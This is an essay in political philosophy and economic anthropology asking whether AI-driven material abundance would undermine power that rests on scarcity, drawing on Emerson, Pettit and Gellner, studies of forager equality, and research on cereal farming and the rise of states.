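# Does material abundance undermine power that depends on scarcity?

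## What would it mean for abundance to undermine power?

Much of the power people have held over one another has depended on scarcity. A landlord could give orders to a tenant who had no other land to farm, and a mill owner could give orders to a worker who had no other way to earn a wage. Ernest Gellner, a twentieth-century philosopher and social anthropologist, argued that scarcity made domination almost unavoidable in farming societies. Suppose artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could provide food, housing, medicine and most services for everyone at very little cost, so that nobody needed to go hungry or work. What power would people still have over one another?

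If machines made goods abundant, those who hold power by controlling scarce goods might lose it. Or that power might pass to whoever owned the machines, and people would depend on those owners as completely as peasants once depended on the keeper of the granary. Both answers sound plausible while "scarcity" and "power" are loosely defined, so both terms need careful definitions.

### Scarcity and abundance

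Something is scarce when there is not enough of it to meet everyone's wants, so one person's use leaves less for others. Scarcity is broader than poverty, since a rich city where everyone eats well can still have too few flats with sea views. *AI and the Economy* (2026) starts from the textbook version, in which wants are virtually unlimited and resources are not. On that view, AI can make information, design and analysis very cheap without ending scarcity, because land, energy and human time remain limited.

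Abundance therefore has to mean something more modest than the end of scarcity. A society has abundance when it can produce basic goods and most ordinary ones for everyone at very low cost. It may still fail to distribute them to everyone.

Even a very low price doesn't show that abundance has undermined power. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy with one cheap automated good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. If the automated good falls to a tenth of its old price and people use ten times as much of it, it ties up as many resources as before. Song also finds that high consumption can coexist with concentrated access to whatever stays fixed. Among the model's limitations, Song mentions that control rights can matter beyond the income they bring in. This limitation is central to the question of power, because an owner may care less about collecting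 rent than about being able to refuse access.

### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a simple account of where that ability comes from. He objected to treating power as something a person has, like height, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Saying that someone "has power" is therefore meaningless unless we add over whom.

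Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he located its source in B. B depends on A to the extent that B wants something A can grant or refuse. The dependence rises with how much B wants it and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. In his notation, with P for power and D for dependence:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

The first line equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. The second equates B's power over A with A's dependence on B, because in most relations each side depends on the other. The tenant needs the land, and the landlord needs somebody to work it. Emerson called the difference between the two powers the power advantage. He gave no formula for how wanting and availability combine, which he considered an empirical question, so the equations show which way power shifts but not by how much.

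Power in this sense is a potential, so A can have it without ever making a demand. The value of an alternative is what remains after subtracting the expense and difficulty of using it. For example, a job in a distant city does little for a worker who cannot afford to move.

Emerson then listed four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker party can want less or find another source. It can also make the stronger party care more about the relation, typically by offering status, or join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. His example of the last is trade unions. Abundance looks like finding another source on a large scale, but only if the new supply comes from someone other than the stronger party. Power-holders (the people, companies or states whose advantage is in question) have a strong incentive to prevent that. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026),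 a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, credits the economist Albert Hirschman with observing that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence it has created.

### One well, more water, ten wells

If one person owns a village's only well and the next source is a day's walk away, the villagers depend on the owner for water. The owner can charge a high price, but he can also ask for a day's labour or a vote, since Emerson's definition doesn't limit the kind of demand that dependence can support.

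Suppose the owner now drills deeper and the well yields ten times as much water. The village has plenty by any ordinary standard, and the price may well fall, but a villager whom the owner turns away is as thirsty as before and has as far to walk. The villagers no longer compete with each other for a share, which should make it easier to stand together against the owner. Emerson expected coalitions to form where the weaker parties can enjoy the benefit jointly. But the villagers would still have to organise, and the owner would still control access to the well.

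Finally, ten ordinary wells with ten owners could replace the deep well and supply the same total amount of water. A villager turned away at one well could then walk to the next, so each owner's power would shrink to roughly the inconvenience of that walk. More sources remove the dependence that more water from a single owner leaves in place.

Real wells behave somewhat like this. Jacoby, Murgai and Rehman (2001), in *Monopoly Power and Distribution in Fragmented Markets*, examined 886 groundwater transactions over 18 months on one irrigation channel in Pakistan's Punjab. The pumps had spare capacity, running for 16 hours or more on only about 5% of the days they operated. Owners still charged outside buyers about 9 rupees an hour more than they charged their own tenants, on an average outside price of 32 rupees. Although the channel had 18 wells by the end, most farmers could use only the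 nearest one or two because water seeps away in unlined ditches. Owners had a reason to charge their tenants less, since they usually took half of the crop grown with the water.

However, the same study found no price difference at three of the eight wells that sold to both groups, and Jacoby and colleagues judged the overall harm to efficiency and equity to be limited. Farmers could also swap turns at the canal as a partial substitute for well water.

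Buyers are more vulnerable to a seller when they have no substitute. Eco-Business' *‘Water lords’ extort drought-stricken farmers in Bangladesh* describes a neighbourhood with one pump owner and no other irrigation. According to one farmer, the hourly price of water for a plot of about an eighth of a hectare rose from 180 taka to 500 during a heatwave. The drought itself explains some of that rise. The farmer's dependence on the owner is clearer from his remark that they would starve if the owner stopped selling.

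Wider ownership does not necessarily weaken sellers' power either. Mukherji (2004), in *Groundwater Markets in Ganga-Meghna-Brahmaputra Basin*, reviewed 13 studies from India and Bangladesh, where pump ownership had spread from mainly the richest farmers to medium and small ones. But water in north Bihar sold for about twice the cost of pumping in the early 1970s and for two and a half to three times the cost in a study published in 1997. Some researchers attribute such margins to business risk rather than monopoly, so these prices do not prove that the sellers kept their power. They do show that counting wells is not enough to judge that power, which depends on whether a particular buyer can realistically leave a particular seller. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the same point about digital markets: a rival product that is available in theory does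 little for people who cannot in practice switch provider, negotiate or obtain a review.

The ten wells face a deeper objection. *Structural domination and freedom in the labor market* sets out the political theorist Robert Taylor's argument that no employer can impose his will on workers who have varied options and can leave easily. But nineteenth-century labour radicals complained, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) recounts, that a worker without land or tools could not produce anything without working for some boss, however free he was to choose which. In the village, likewise, a person can walk away from any one owner but not from all ten, and if the ten agree on terms among themselves, they have the power of a single owner. A well in every yard would answer the objection, and the strongest hopes for abundance are hopes for that kind of independence.

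### Comfort without freedom

So far the owner has been grasping. Suppose instead that he is kind, never refuses anybody and charges nothing. Is anything still wrong?

The philosopher Philip Pettit works in the republican tradition, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome and has no connection with any modern party. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that a person is dominated in a choice when someone else has the power to interfere in it at will, whether or not they use that power. Interference covers removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it or credibly threatening any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but doesn't, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

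In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Frank Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary (unchecked) power over them. He measures dependence by how hard it is to leave the relationship, which is close to Emerson's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard illustration, a group of slaves with a well-meaning master. If he feeds them well and leaves them alone, their lives are better than those of slaves with a cruel master. But they are still slaves, and he may change his mind, or die and leave them to his son. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A population living in comfort on whatever the owners of the machines chose to give it would be in a similar position, however much they gave.

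Critics reply that this view counts too much as domination. Any strong neighbour could knock a weaker one down, and every parent has enormous power over a small child. If mere capacity is domination, it is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. Pettit answers that people need only enough security in the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can provide some of that security, and law much of the rest. This seems a fair answer about the neighbour but a less complete one about the parent. Neither case does much to excuse the kind master, because the law supports his power.

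Others wonder whether freedom from domination is anything more than a reliable expectation of being left alone. They ask what subjects would lack if their master were certain to be kind. Republicans reply that the remedy is to make him less of a master, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says can be done by curbing his arbitrary power or by reducing his subjects' dependence on him. Laws and courts curb his power, while abundance can at best reduce dependence. Abundance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom, though it could still help a great deal.

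### Three claims

When people say that abundance would undermine power, they usually mean at least one of three things, and some of these could be true while others are false.

One claim is that abundance removes the *means* of domination. If bread is available everywhere, nobody can rule by threatening to withhold it. In Emerson's terms, B's dependence on A (Dba) falls, and A's power over B falls with it. As in the example of the wells, this holds only if no single power-holder controls the supply. The claim also applies only to power that works through goods, since a neighbour with weapons can frighten a man with plenty of food as easily as a hungry one.

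A different claim is that abundance removes the motive for seizing power. People have often seized power to get wealth, and they would have less reason to do so if wealth were freely available. This would reduce interference, which is well worth having. But by Pettit's definition, a power-holder who is able to interfere still dominates others even with no reason to interfere, as the kind master does.

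The remaining claim is that abundance could strengthen power. Power-holders have been restrained by their need for other people to grow the food, staff the offices and fight the wars, because those people can refuse. Abundance that comes from machines may remove the need for their cooperation. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes labour as dispensable before the Industrial Revolution, as the bottleneck of the economy since then, and as having no special role once machines can do everything people do. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) argues that production that needs little or no wage labour weakens the historical link between owning capital and having obligations to the population.

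The danger here is power concentration, in which a small group can decide matters for everyone else without needing their consent or cooperation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a broader description that also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Keeping the two separate helps, because a small group could share the benefits generously and still decide everything.

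The first two claims describe effects that favour freedom and the third describes one that threatens it, but a single change in technology can cause all three at once. An example with invented numbers shows how the means and the need for cooperation can work in opposite directions. On a scale of dependence from 0 to 10, a worker depends on a factory owner at 8 and the owner depends on the worker at 5, so the owner's advantage is 3. Machines then take over the work, and the owner's dependence drops to 0. If the worker must still get the necessities of life from that owner, the worker's dependence stays at 8 and the owner's advantage rises to 8. If the machines are just as productive but a dozen unconnected suppliers offer the same goods for almost nothing, the worker's dependence falls to perhaps 1, and so does the owner's advantage.

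## How did Gellner trace domination to scarcity?

In Gellner's account of farming societies, whoever guards the granary decides who eats. He thought the guards' power also depended on conditions other than scarcity, and these matter a great deal for what abundance could change.

Gellner had lived in several kinds of society. He grew up in Prague in a Jewish family, which moved to England in 1939 when Germany occupied the city, and he later taught at the London School of Economics. From 1954 he did fieldwork in Morocco's High Atlas mountains, where tribes kept order without a strong state. The Cambridge anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (2000), in *Ernest Gellner and the Conditions of the Exit*, thinks this background helped Gellner see modern freedom as a puzzle. The puzzle was how anyone had escaped the rule of armed men and priests, who had ruled over farmers for most of recorded history.

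### Three stages, three activities

In *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988), Gellner divided history into three stages according to how people get their living (Heller reprints the relevant pages in *#37 Gellner’s Fundamental Structure of History*). Foragers hunt and gather, and have little or no means of storing wealth. Agrarian societies grow and store food, and accumulate tools, weapons and treasure. In industrial societies only a minority grow food, and technology improves fast enough to outpace population growth. Societies don't have to move from one stage to the next, and many don't, but Gellner thought that none could go straight from foraging to industry.

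The plough, the sword and the book stand for production, coercion and cognition. Coercion means making people comply by force or the threat of it. Cognition covers what people take to be true and who has the authority to tell them. W. G. Runciman, reviewing Gellner's book for the London Review of Books, compares these three categories with medieval Europe's division into those who work, those who fight and those who pray. Gellner found the same division in literate farming societies everywhere, whether Christian, Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic or Hindu.

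Gellner sorted societies by how they feed themselves, but he denied that this was economic determinism. In his view, as the pages in Heller show, the way people produce things sets their problems but does not dictate their solutions. This complicates any attempt to use his work to argue that abundance brings freedom. A new way of making things would change what people fight over and what they can offer one another, but it would leave open who would hold power.

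### From the store to the ruler

In *Nationalism*, Gellner starts from the premise that technology in agrarian societies hardly changes. Farmers with no better seeds or tools than their grandparents had can grow more only by using more land or more labour. Good land runs out, and each extra worker on the same field adds less than the one before, so output is limited. But the population keeps growing, because families want children, especially sons, to work the land and defend it. Eventually the society can barely feed itself, and a failed harvest brings famine.

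When output is capped, one person's gain is another's loss. If a village can grow only 1,000 sacks of grain a year, a household that raises its share from 10 sacks to 20 leaves 10 fewer for its neighbours, however honestly it does so.

The grain also has to last until the next harvest, so somebody must store it, guard it and divide it. Gellner wrote that no principle for dividing it is "either self-justifying or self-enforcing" (quoted in Macfarlane, 1992, *Ernest Gellner and the Mystery of Modernity*). Whether the villagers shared it equally, by need or by how much each had planted, somebody would have reason to object, and perhaps to break into the store. Gellner concluded that surplus and storage make coercion unavoidable. Those who enforce the division are well placed to decide it too, and everyone else's main concern is to avoid being among the last to receive grain.

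Gellner wrote that in a famine "men starve according to rank". The guards open the store to people with a recognised claim and turn away the rest. He pointed out that *makhzen*, the North African name for the state, shares a root with words for a store. He took this literally, writing that government "is the control of the store". The origin of a word is weak evidence for how a state arose, but it describes his mechanism well.

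If rank decides who eats, people gain more by seeking rank than by growing more grain. An unusually good crop mostly attracts tax collectors and thieves. Gellner cites a saying from medieval Spain that war was a quicker and more honourable way to riches than trade. The upper ranks admired honour and skill at intimidation and looked down on work. Peasants could seldom leave for a kinder lord, because law or custom tied them to the land. Gellner repeats the usual explanation that serfdom eased in western Europe after the Black Death because labour was short and the gentry had to treat people better to keep them. In Emerson's terms, the lords had come to depend more on their peasants.

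Armed men also need to know who is on their side and who gives the orders. Priests supplied the doctrines and rituals that settled both questions, so they shared in power. Writing made priests more powerful. In *Culture in Agrarian Society*, Gellner (1983) ranks the arrival of literacy in importance with the arrival of the state. Only some people in a farming society could ever read.

Stagnant output makes people compete for rank, and that competition is part of what keeps output stagnant. Gellner thought the philosophers of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment had described this world accurately but misunderstood its cause. They blamed superstition and stupidity, and some of them looked forward to strangling the last king with the entrails of the last priest. He answered that killing kings and priests would not by itself end the agrarian world, because stored grain would still need guards.

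The weakest step in Gellner's argument is from guarding to ruling. A village could take turns at guard duty, or fit the granary with two locks and give the keys to rival families. Gellner knew that some tribes kept collective storehouses, and in a passage in Macfarlane he counted them as one variety of the same violently enforced system. So he must mean that somebody has to enforce the division, not necessarily a king. This is easier to believe, but it makes domination by a single ruler only one possible outcome.

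### Kings or cousins

Gellner wrote, in a line that Macfarlane quotes, that agrarian man "must be subject to either kings or cousins", and is often subject to both.

Macfarlane quotes Gellner as saying that where no ruler protects property, what people own is hardly distinguishable from what they can defend. A man alone can defend very little, so he needs relatives who will take up arms when someone steals his sheep. In return, they expect him to take their side in quarrels, marry as they see fit and keep the family's rites. In *The Civil and the Sacred*, Gellner (1990) describes tribesmen who have to go along with their paternal cousins in almost every part of life. These tribes could be fairly equal, and some praised liberty, as the citizens of ancient Mediterranean cities had, but Gellner thought a modern person would find either way of life stifling. He valued civil society, meaning associations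 that are strong enough to hold a government to account but unarmed, and that people can join or leave as they please.

Tribes bound by kinship could resist a king, at least for a while. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville observed in nineteenth-century Algeria that an emir commanded tribes rather than isolated individuals, as a European king did, and that each tribe could resist him as an organised body. But the emir Abd-el-Kader raised regular troops and subdued the tribes one at a time, although together they could easily have imposed their will on him. Gellner saw no lasting escape from domination in this contest. He thought power in the dry lands of the Muslim world shifted back and forth between central rulers and tribes for centuries.

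Scarcity of food explains only part of the cousins' power. The rest comes from the need for protection. If food were free but nobody could rely on a court or a police force, a person would still need armed relatives and would still have to keep them happy. Abundance could therefore weaken the power a king gets from controlling stored food and leave the cousins' power much as it was.

### Why scarcity is not enough

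Gellner thought coercion became unavoidable when people began to store a surplus. Among foragers, who had few possessions and no reserves, it was optional because they had so little to guard. If scarcity by itself produced domination, foragers should have been the most dominated people of all. Gellner liked a saying attributed to the prophet Muhammad, which Macfarlane quotes, that subjection enters the house with the plough.

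According to the passages in Macfarlane, Gellner thought coercion became pervasive because agrarian societies combined a stored surplus with technology that did not improve. Scarcity gave people a reason to compete, and the surplus gave them something worth seizing. Without better technology, they could not get more peacefully by raising output. "Scarcity" is therefore at best shorthand for Gellner's explanation of domination.

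The longer version does not imply, as the short one does, that any large increase in goods should weaken rulers. Gellner warned, in another line that Macfarlane quotes, that better technology "on its own may simply strengthen domination". If a lord controls the granary, he can use the extra grain from a better plough to pay more guards.

Gellner allowed exceptions for nomads, some peasants in hard-to-reach country, and sometimes trading cities, which managed to live without a central master. Nomads and mountain peasants fit his mechanism rather well, since nomads can move their herds away from tax collectors and mountains slow down soldiers. The cities fit less well, because a rich port is an obvious target. Runciman adds, in the London Review of Books, growers with digging sticks whose surplus could sometimes match that of farmers with ploughs. Gellner's stages don't cover such people, who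 would make a good test of whether what matters is the size of a surplus or the ease of seizing it. Archaeologists and economists have since run roughly that kind of test.

### The way out

By this logic the agrarian world should have lasted forever, and Gellner never claimed to have fully explained why it did not. He called the escape from it a miracle and listed conditions that made it possible in north-western Europe.

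One condition was free inquiry. Church and state each wanted a monopoly of power, but neither could get it. Macfarlane reports Gellner's suggestion that this stalemate left room for free inquiry, which an alliance of rulers and priests would have suppressed. Free inquiry helped produce science, which kept technology improving, so the limit on output began to rise and kept rising.

Gellner also had to explain why rulers did not seize the new wealth, as they usually had before. Trading cities in Italy, southern Germany and the Hanseatic League had prospered for a time before stronger military powers overran them. Part of his answer, in the passages that Macfarlane collects, is that early growth was too slow to frighten anyone, and that by the time people in power understood what was happening, they could no longer stop it.

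The other part of his reply is the bribery fund, his name for the proceeds of growth used to buy consent that would otherwise require force. *Gellner on Modernity* (Skalník, 2003), a review of Michael Lessnoff's book on Gellner, explains that absolute monarchs had already subdued the lesser "thugs", Gellner's word for men who lived by force, and that a monarch might well have become the biggest thug of all. Instead, growth produced enough wealth to buy the old rulers' consent. The aristocracy was not a closed caste, so its members could marry into new wealth instead of stealing it, and they could tax it after it had grown.

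Growth makes such a bargain easier, as an invented example shows. A lord takes a tenth of a merchant's income of 100, which gives him 10. If the income is fixed, he can get 20 only by doubling his rate, which leaves the merchant with 80 instead of 90. If the income doubles to 200, the lord gets 20 at the old rate and the merchant keeps 180, so both gain without a fight.

Gellner thought growth also won the consent of ordinary people. He wrote in *Conditions of Liberty* (1994) that a majority can have an interest in conforming without intimidation only when total wealth is growing, and Macfarlane takes this to be the basis of Gellner's view of democracy. In an interview quoted in Reviews in History, Gellner called growth "a kind of universal bribery fund". He added that growth keeps changing the jobs people do, which requires a measure of equality. It is hard to keep people in inherited ranks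 if their children will need to do different work.

However, the lord who takes his bribe of 20 leaves the merchant alone because he profits from doing so. If he could still seize everything once that stopped being profitable, he still dominates the merchant by Pettit's definition. The fund explains why rulers held back long enough for growth to continue, but something else had to make their restraint permanent.

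Gellner thought that rivalry between states discouraged rulers from suppressing their producers. In a single great empire, rulers could suppress them and never learn what they had lost. Europe had many states that fought each other constantly, and those that tolerated prosperous producers could pay for stronger forces than their neighbours. The Dutch and the English, whom Gellner called nations of shopkeepers, repeatedly beat countries that prized martial display. Other states had to copy them or fall behind. Macfarlane quotes Gellner's strongest version of the claim, that no state survived this rivalry if it treated its producers harshly or drove them to emigrate.

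Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since Russia kept serfdom until 1861 and was a great power for much of that time. It is more believable as a pressure that worked slowly and unevenly. It also means that rulers went easier on producers because they needed their output to win wars, not because there was plenty. A central question about who would gain from AI is whether it would break that link between free producers and strong states.

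Macfarlane also doubts that growth follows once rulers stop plundering. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had long periods of peace, fairly light taxes and a firm legal system, yet its technology and science barely advanced. Gellner seems to have assumed that production would take off by itself once nobody was suppressing it. If Macfarlane is right, restraint by rulers was necessary for the escape but far from sufficient.

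### Violence becomes optional again

In *An Anthropological View of War and Violence*, Gellner (1992) condensed much of this into what he called a new law of three stages, which he offered as a stark first hypothesis. He proposed that violence was at first "contingent and optional". It then became pervasive and compulsory, and military skill became central to what people admired. In the third stage, which he thought the world was entering around 1990, violence is optional again, but also "counter-productive, and probably fatal". The historian of anthropology George Stocking, reviewing the collection in which the essay later appeared, matches these stages to foraging, farming and the period after both farming and Soviet communism.

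The law follows from Gellner's earlier argument. Foragers had no stored food to defend, so they could choose whether to fight, but farmers had to defend their stores or soon lose them. Once growth makes production a better route to wealth and strength, plunder no longer makes sense, and with modern weapons it may be suicidal.

But the kind master dominates his slaves without violence, so Gellner's third stage could fully arrive while many people still lived at someone else's mercy. The law is about whether power-holders will need to use force, and much less about whether they will have power.

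### When growth stops, or people have enough

In the mid-1970s, when British growth had stalled and prices were soaring, Gellner worried about what would happen to a society that relied on growth for consent once growth stopped. He wrote of a "Danegeld state", after the tribute that Anglo-Saxon kings paid Viking raiders to leave them alone. The comparison is uncomfortable because raiders who have received tribute tend to come back, whether or not the treasury can afford it.

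Abundance could also weaken the fund, because a bribe works only if the recipient wants it. People who already have all the food, clothes and gadgets they could use would have little reason to behave well in return for more. They might still want to stand above other people, but growth cannot give everyone that. Goods whose value lies in having more or better than others are called positional goods, and Gellner took them seriously. *Our protected guardians*, a Times Higher Education review of his *Conditions of Liberty*, objects that such goods need not be finite or bad for growth, because people seek status in different ways and the market can keep creating new ways to achieve it.

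This is a good reply about most kinds of status. A town's best chess player and its best gardener need not compete with each other. But the reply fails for command over an army or a government, because creating a second top position would mean creating a second state. Rivalry over positions of that kind matters most for domination.

Gellner made no firm prediction about any of this, except that the next trend would not simply continue the last. *Plough, Sword, and Book* ends with a chapter on prospects, which includes a section on the future of coercion. According to Runciman in the London Review of Books, the possibilities Gellner raises in the book include disruptive countercultures, endemic civil wars, a return to ritual and a self-defeating pursuit of consumption in "a perpetual potlatch". A potlatch was a feast on the north-west coast of North America at which hosts gave away or destroyed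 wealth to gain standing.

The list is gloomy for someone who thought growth had made freedom possible. It includes no case where power fades because people have enough. In the civil wars and the potlatch, people who are rich by any earlier standard still compete for control or rank. Gellner did think that decency had become easier. When goods were scarce, a person could lose everything by behaving well, so few people could be expected to do it. Industrial society removed that excuse, but he thought this only made widespread decency possible.

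### Was the farming world all one thing?

When *Plough, Sword, and Book* appeared, the anthropologist Adam Kuper praised it in the *New Statesman* but remarked that deductive history on such a scale "cannot be proved right or wrong". That may be true of the whole book, but Macfarlane thought one part of it was wrong.

Macfarlane complains that Gellner lumps all farming societies together. Gellner's agrarian stage covers everything from nomadic herders to the dense populations of India and China, with nearly every known system of kinship, religion and government. Macfarlane argues that fourteenth-century England, though agrarian, was very different from Bohemia, Ghana, Peru or China at the same date. A historian can search those differences for what allowed England to escape the agrarian stage, which would be inexplicable if all agrarian societies had been alike.

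Gellner placed feudal society on the old side of the great divide, among societies where birth fixes a person's status. Macfarlane, following the legal historians Henry Maine and F. W. Maitland, thinks feudalism rested on contract, because lord and vassal agreed to the duties they owed each other. In most of Europe these contracts gradually turned back into inherited status, but in England they did not. On this account, part of what Gellner credited to science and growth had existed for centuries before either took off.

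In a reply published in 1996, the year after his death, Gellner insisted that farming societies do share a structure and are "doomed" by the logic of their situation to remain what they are. To the charge that this made modern industrial civilisation inexplicable, he replied, as Macfarlane reports, "It is." He thought agrarian society could not have a balance between powers, even by accident. He accepted that something had nevertheless broken the pattern, and said this should leave us puzzled about what kind of explanation to look for.

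This is candid, but it doesn't really meet the objection. If an argument concludes that something cannot happen and it happens anyway, one of its premises was probably too strong. Here, that may well be the premise that a ceiling on output leaves no room for a balance of power. If agreements bound English lords when farm output was still low, then law and custom could restrain power under scarcity, and domination was less inevitable than Gellner believed. It is less clear how much this protected English peasants, because the contracts that impressed Maitland were mostly between lords and their vassals, and many of the people who grew the grain were serfs.

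## Was it scarcity that first put some people over others?

Until about 10,000 years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, and most archaeologists think they were more or less equals. If scarcity puts some people over others, these foragers should have had plenty to live on.

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1972) argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that hunters could easily satisfy all their material wants, although they used less energy per head than any other human group. Most of his colleagues pictured hunters on an "incessant quest for food", with little leisure. In Sahlins's account, hunters could escape scarcity without producing much because they wanted little, which he called the "Zen road to affluence" (quoted in Xenos 2021).

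Some specialists never accepted Sahlins's view that foragers lived in plenty. Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, brings together their evidence and asks how hard foragers worked and how well they ate. The dispute matters less for explaining domination than it might seem. If Sahlins was right, foragers had neither scarcity nor masters, which fits the theory that scarcity produces domination. If his critics are right, many foragers faced scarcity and still had no masters, so scarcity cannot have been enough to produce domination. Either way, something else must explain how foragers stayed equal.

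### People who ate the same day

James Woodburn, a British anthropologist who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, offered an explanation in 1982. In what he called immediate-return societies, people eat their food within days of getting it and store almost nothing. In delayed-return societies, people wait much longer for the results of their work, and they hold on to what it yields. Nearly all farmers live this way, and so do many foragers, who may own boats, nets, weirs or stores of dried food.

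The extracts in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* show how equality worked in practice. A Hadza man needed nobody's permission to hunt, gather or draw water. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, about 13% of people moved to another camp for good each year, and another 35% divided their time between two or three camps. The "owners" of an area could not refuse a polite newcomer who had relatives or in-laws there. In Emerson's terms, everyone had other sources of what they needed, so nobody had much power over anyone else. Every man also owned hunting weapons that could just as easily kill a person, and a bully had no good defence against being shot with a poisoned arrow at night.

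Big game could have given some people power over others, because a few good hunters made most of the kills. They also knew how to dry meat into biltong, which keeps and is light to carry. A successful hunter could have fed his followers and let his rivals go hungry. Camps prevented this by treating the meat as everyone's and by mocking anyone who boasted. A Hadza hunter who had killed something large would sit down quietly and let the others notice the blood on his arrow.

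Hadza men also spent much of their time gambling, which kept knives, beads and metal-tipped arrows circulating. They never staked their bows, their plain arrows for small game or their leather bags, saying these were not valuable enough. Woodburn noticed that these things let a man feed and protect himself, so he kept his independence however badly he gambled.

This evidence only partly supports Gellner. He thought foragers had little or no means of storing wealth, but these people could have stored some and chose not to. Their equality depended on rules they enforced on one another as well as on a lack of stored food.

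The evidence has limits too. Woodburn described adult men and left aside their relations with women, although he thought women in these societies were far more independent than usual. Layton (2005), in *Are immediate-return strategies adaptive?*, argues that "delayed return" lumps together things that need separate explanations, such as technology and the defence of territory. Thomson and colleagues cite Singh and Glowacki's (2022) warning that recent foragers, many of whom farmers had pushed onto poor land, may be a bad guide to people who lived before farming. The Hadza and the !Kung show that people can live without masters, but we can't infer from them that everyone once did.

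### Nobles and slaves without farms

Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America, from southern Alaska to northern California, had more food than most foragers, and far more of them lived under someone else's power. Salmon swam up the rivers in enormous numbers for a few weeks each year, and people dried them and lived on them through the winter. They grew hardly anything except a little tobacco, but many of their communities had permanent villages, hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves.

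The French anthropologist Alain Testart found the same association more widely. Foragers who stored seasonal food tended to be more unequal. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) discusses his work and a study of Californian foragers by Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger. Some of these Californians avoided relying on salmon for centuries, though it was plentiful and nutritious. Tushingham and Bettinger suggest they did so because most of the work comes before the fish is stored. Salmon takes a great deal of effort to catch and dry but almost none to eat afterwards, so a thief gets the benefit of the fisher's work. People who moved from camp to camp could not guard such a store. Those who did turn to salmon settled in permanent villages at about the same time, and their societies became more complex.

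Many women in present-day Malawi, especially those who live alone, use the same logic in reverse. They prefer to grow bitter cassava, a root that is poisonous without lengthy processing. This makes more work for them, but thieves would rather steal the sweet kind.

### Grain against roots

The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali turned this idea into a theory of the state. The usual account, which goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and officials. The three economists object that hunters also became more productive over thousands of years without acquiring kings, apparently because the extra food fed a growing population. Farming spread slowly enough for population growth to absorb its gains in the same way.

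They think the change was in appropriability, meaning how easily someone can find, seize, store and carry off what others produce. Wheat ripens all at once and has to last the year, so it sits in a known place for months. It is also dry, compact and durable. Cassava can stay in the ground until the family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. Roots and tubers are about 70% water, which makes them heavy to transport for the calories they contain. The political scientist James Scott notes that history records no states built on cassava.

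On this account, a ruler does not need an existing surplus. Suppose that 100 farmers grow 100 sacks of grain and eat all of it. A tax collector with armed men takes 15 sacks anyway. Some families go hungry and the population shrinks, but each remaining farmer has more land and grows more. If 80 farmers can grow 95 sacks, they eat 80 and the collector takes 15, year after year. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how taxation can create a surplus that is supposed to have existed first.

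The formal version of the theory adds bandits. Farmers divide their land between cereals, which bandits can loot and an elite can tax, and tubers, which are safe from both. A state can survive only if its taxes cover the cost of keeping bandits away, and that requires cereals to be so much more productive than tubers that farmers plant them despite the tax. In the model, farmers are better off under the elite than among the bandits, though, as with the kind master, this does not make them free. Their gain depends on assuming that the elite sticks to the tax rate it has announced, which real rulers have not always done.

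### Testing it on 952 societies

To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues began with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 societies, most of which ethnographers described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It ranks each society on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state.

Comparing grain growers with everyone else could be misleading, because a chief who wanted taxes might have made his people plant grain. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences the suspected cause but that the effect cannot influence. They chose climate, which chiefs cannot change. For the land around each society, they estimated how many more calories a hectare could yield from the best cereal than from the best root or tuber, with only rainfall and simple methods. If places where the climate favours cereals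 also have more layers of government, the crop is probably the cause. The method fails if climate affects government in some other way, for instance through tropical disease.

Across 952 societies, relying mainly on cereals raised a society's political hierarchy by 1.17 levels, about the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. The estimate was 0.89 after controlling for differences between continents, and 1.06 after also controlling for land productivity. Land productivity itself had an effect of −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Cereal growers were also more likely to support an elite that did not produce its own food, and they seem to have paid heavier taxes, though the tax data cover only 56 societies.

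The *Atlas* describes societies thousands of years after farming began, so the economists also looked further back. They mapped the wild relatives of modern crops to see what early farmers could have domesticated. In AD 450, regions with wild cereals but no wild roots or tubers scored about half a point higher than regions with neither, on a scale from 0 (tribes) to 1 (a state) where the average was 0.38. Regions with both scored no higher than regions with neither. This suggests that farmers who had a choice grew roots or tubers, which were harder to take from them.

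The pattern for ancient cities is similar. Mayshar and colleagues divided the map into one-degree squares and found a city by AD 400 in 21% of squares with only wild cereals and in 1.3% of the others. When they compared squares within the same modern country, the gap fell to about 10 percentage points. They also compared about 4,100 dated archaeological sites from before and after farming began. Traces of settlement increased with farming where it probably began with cereals, but did not detectably increase where people could have started with roots.

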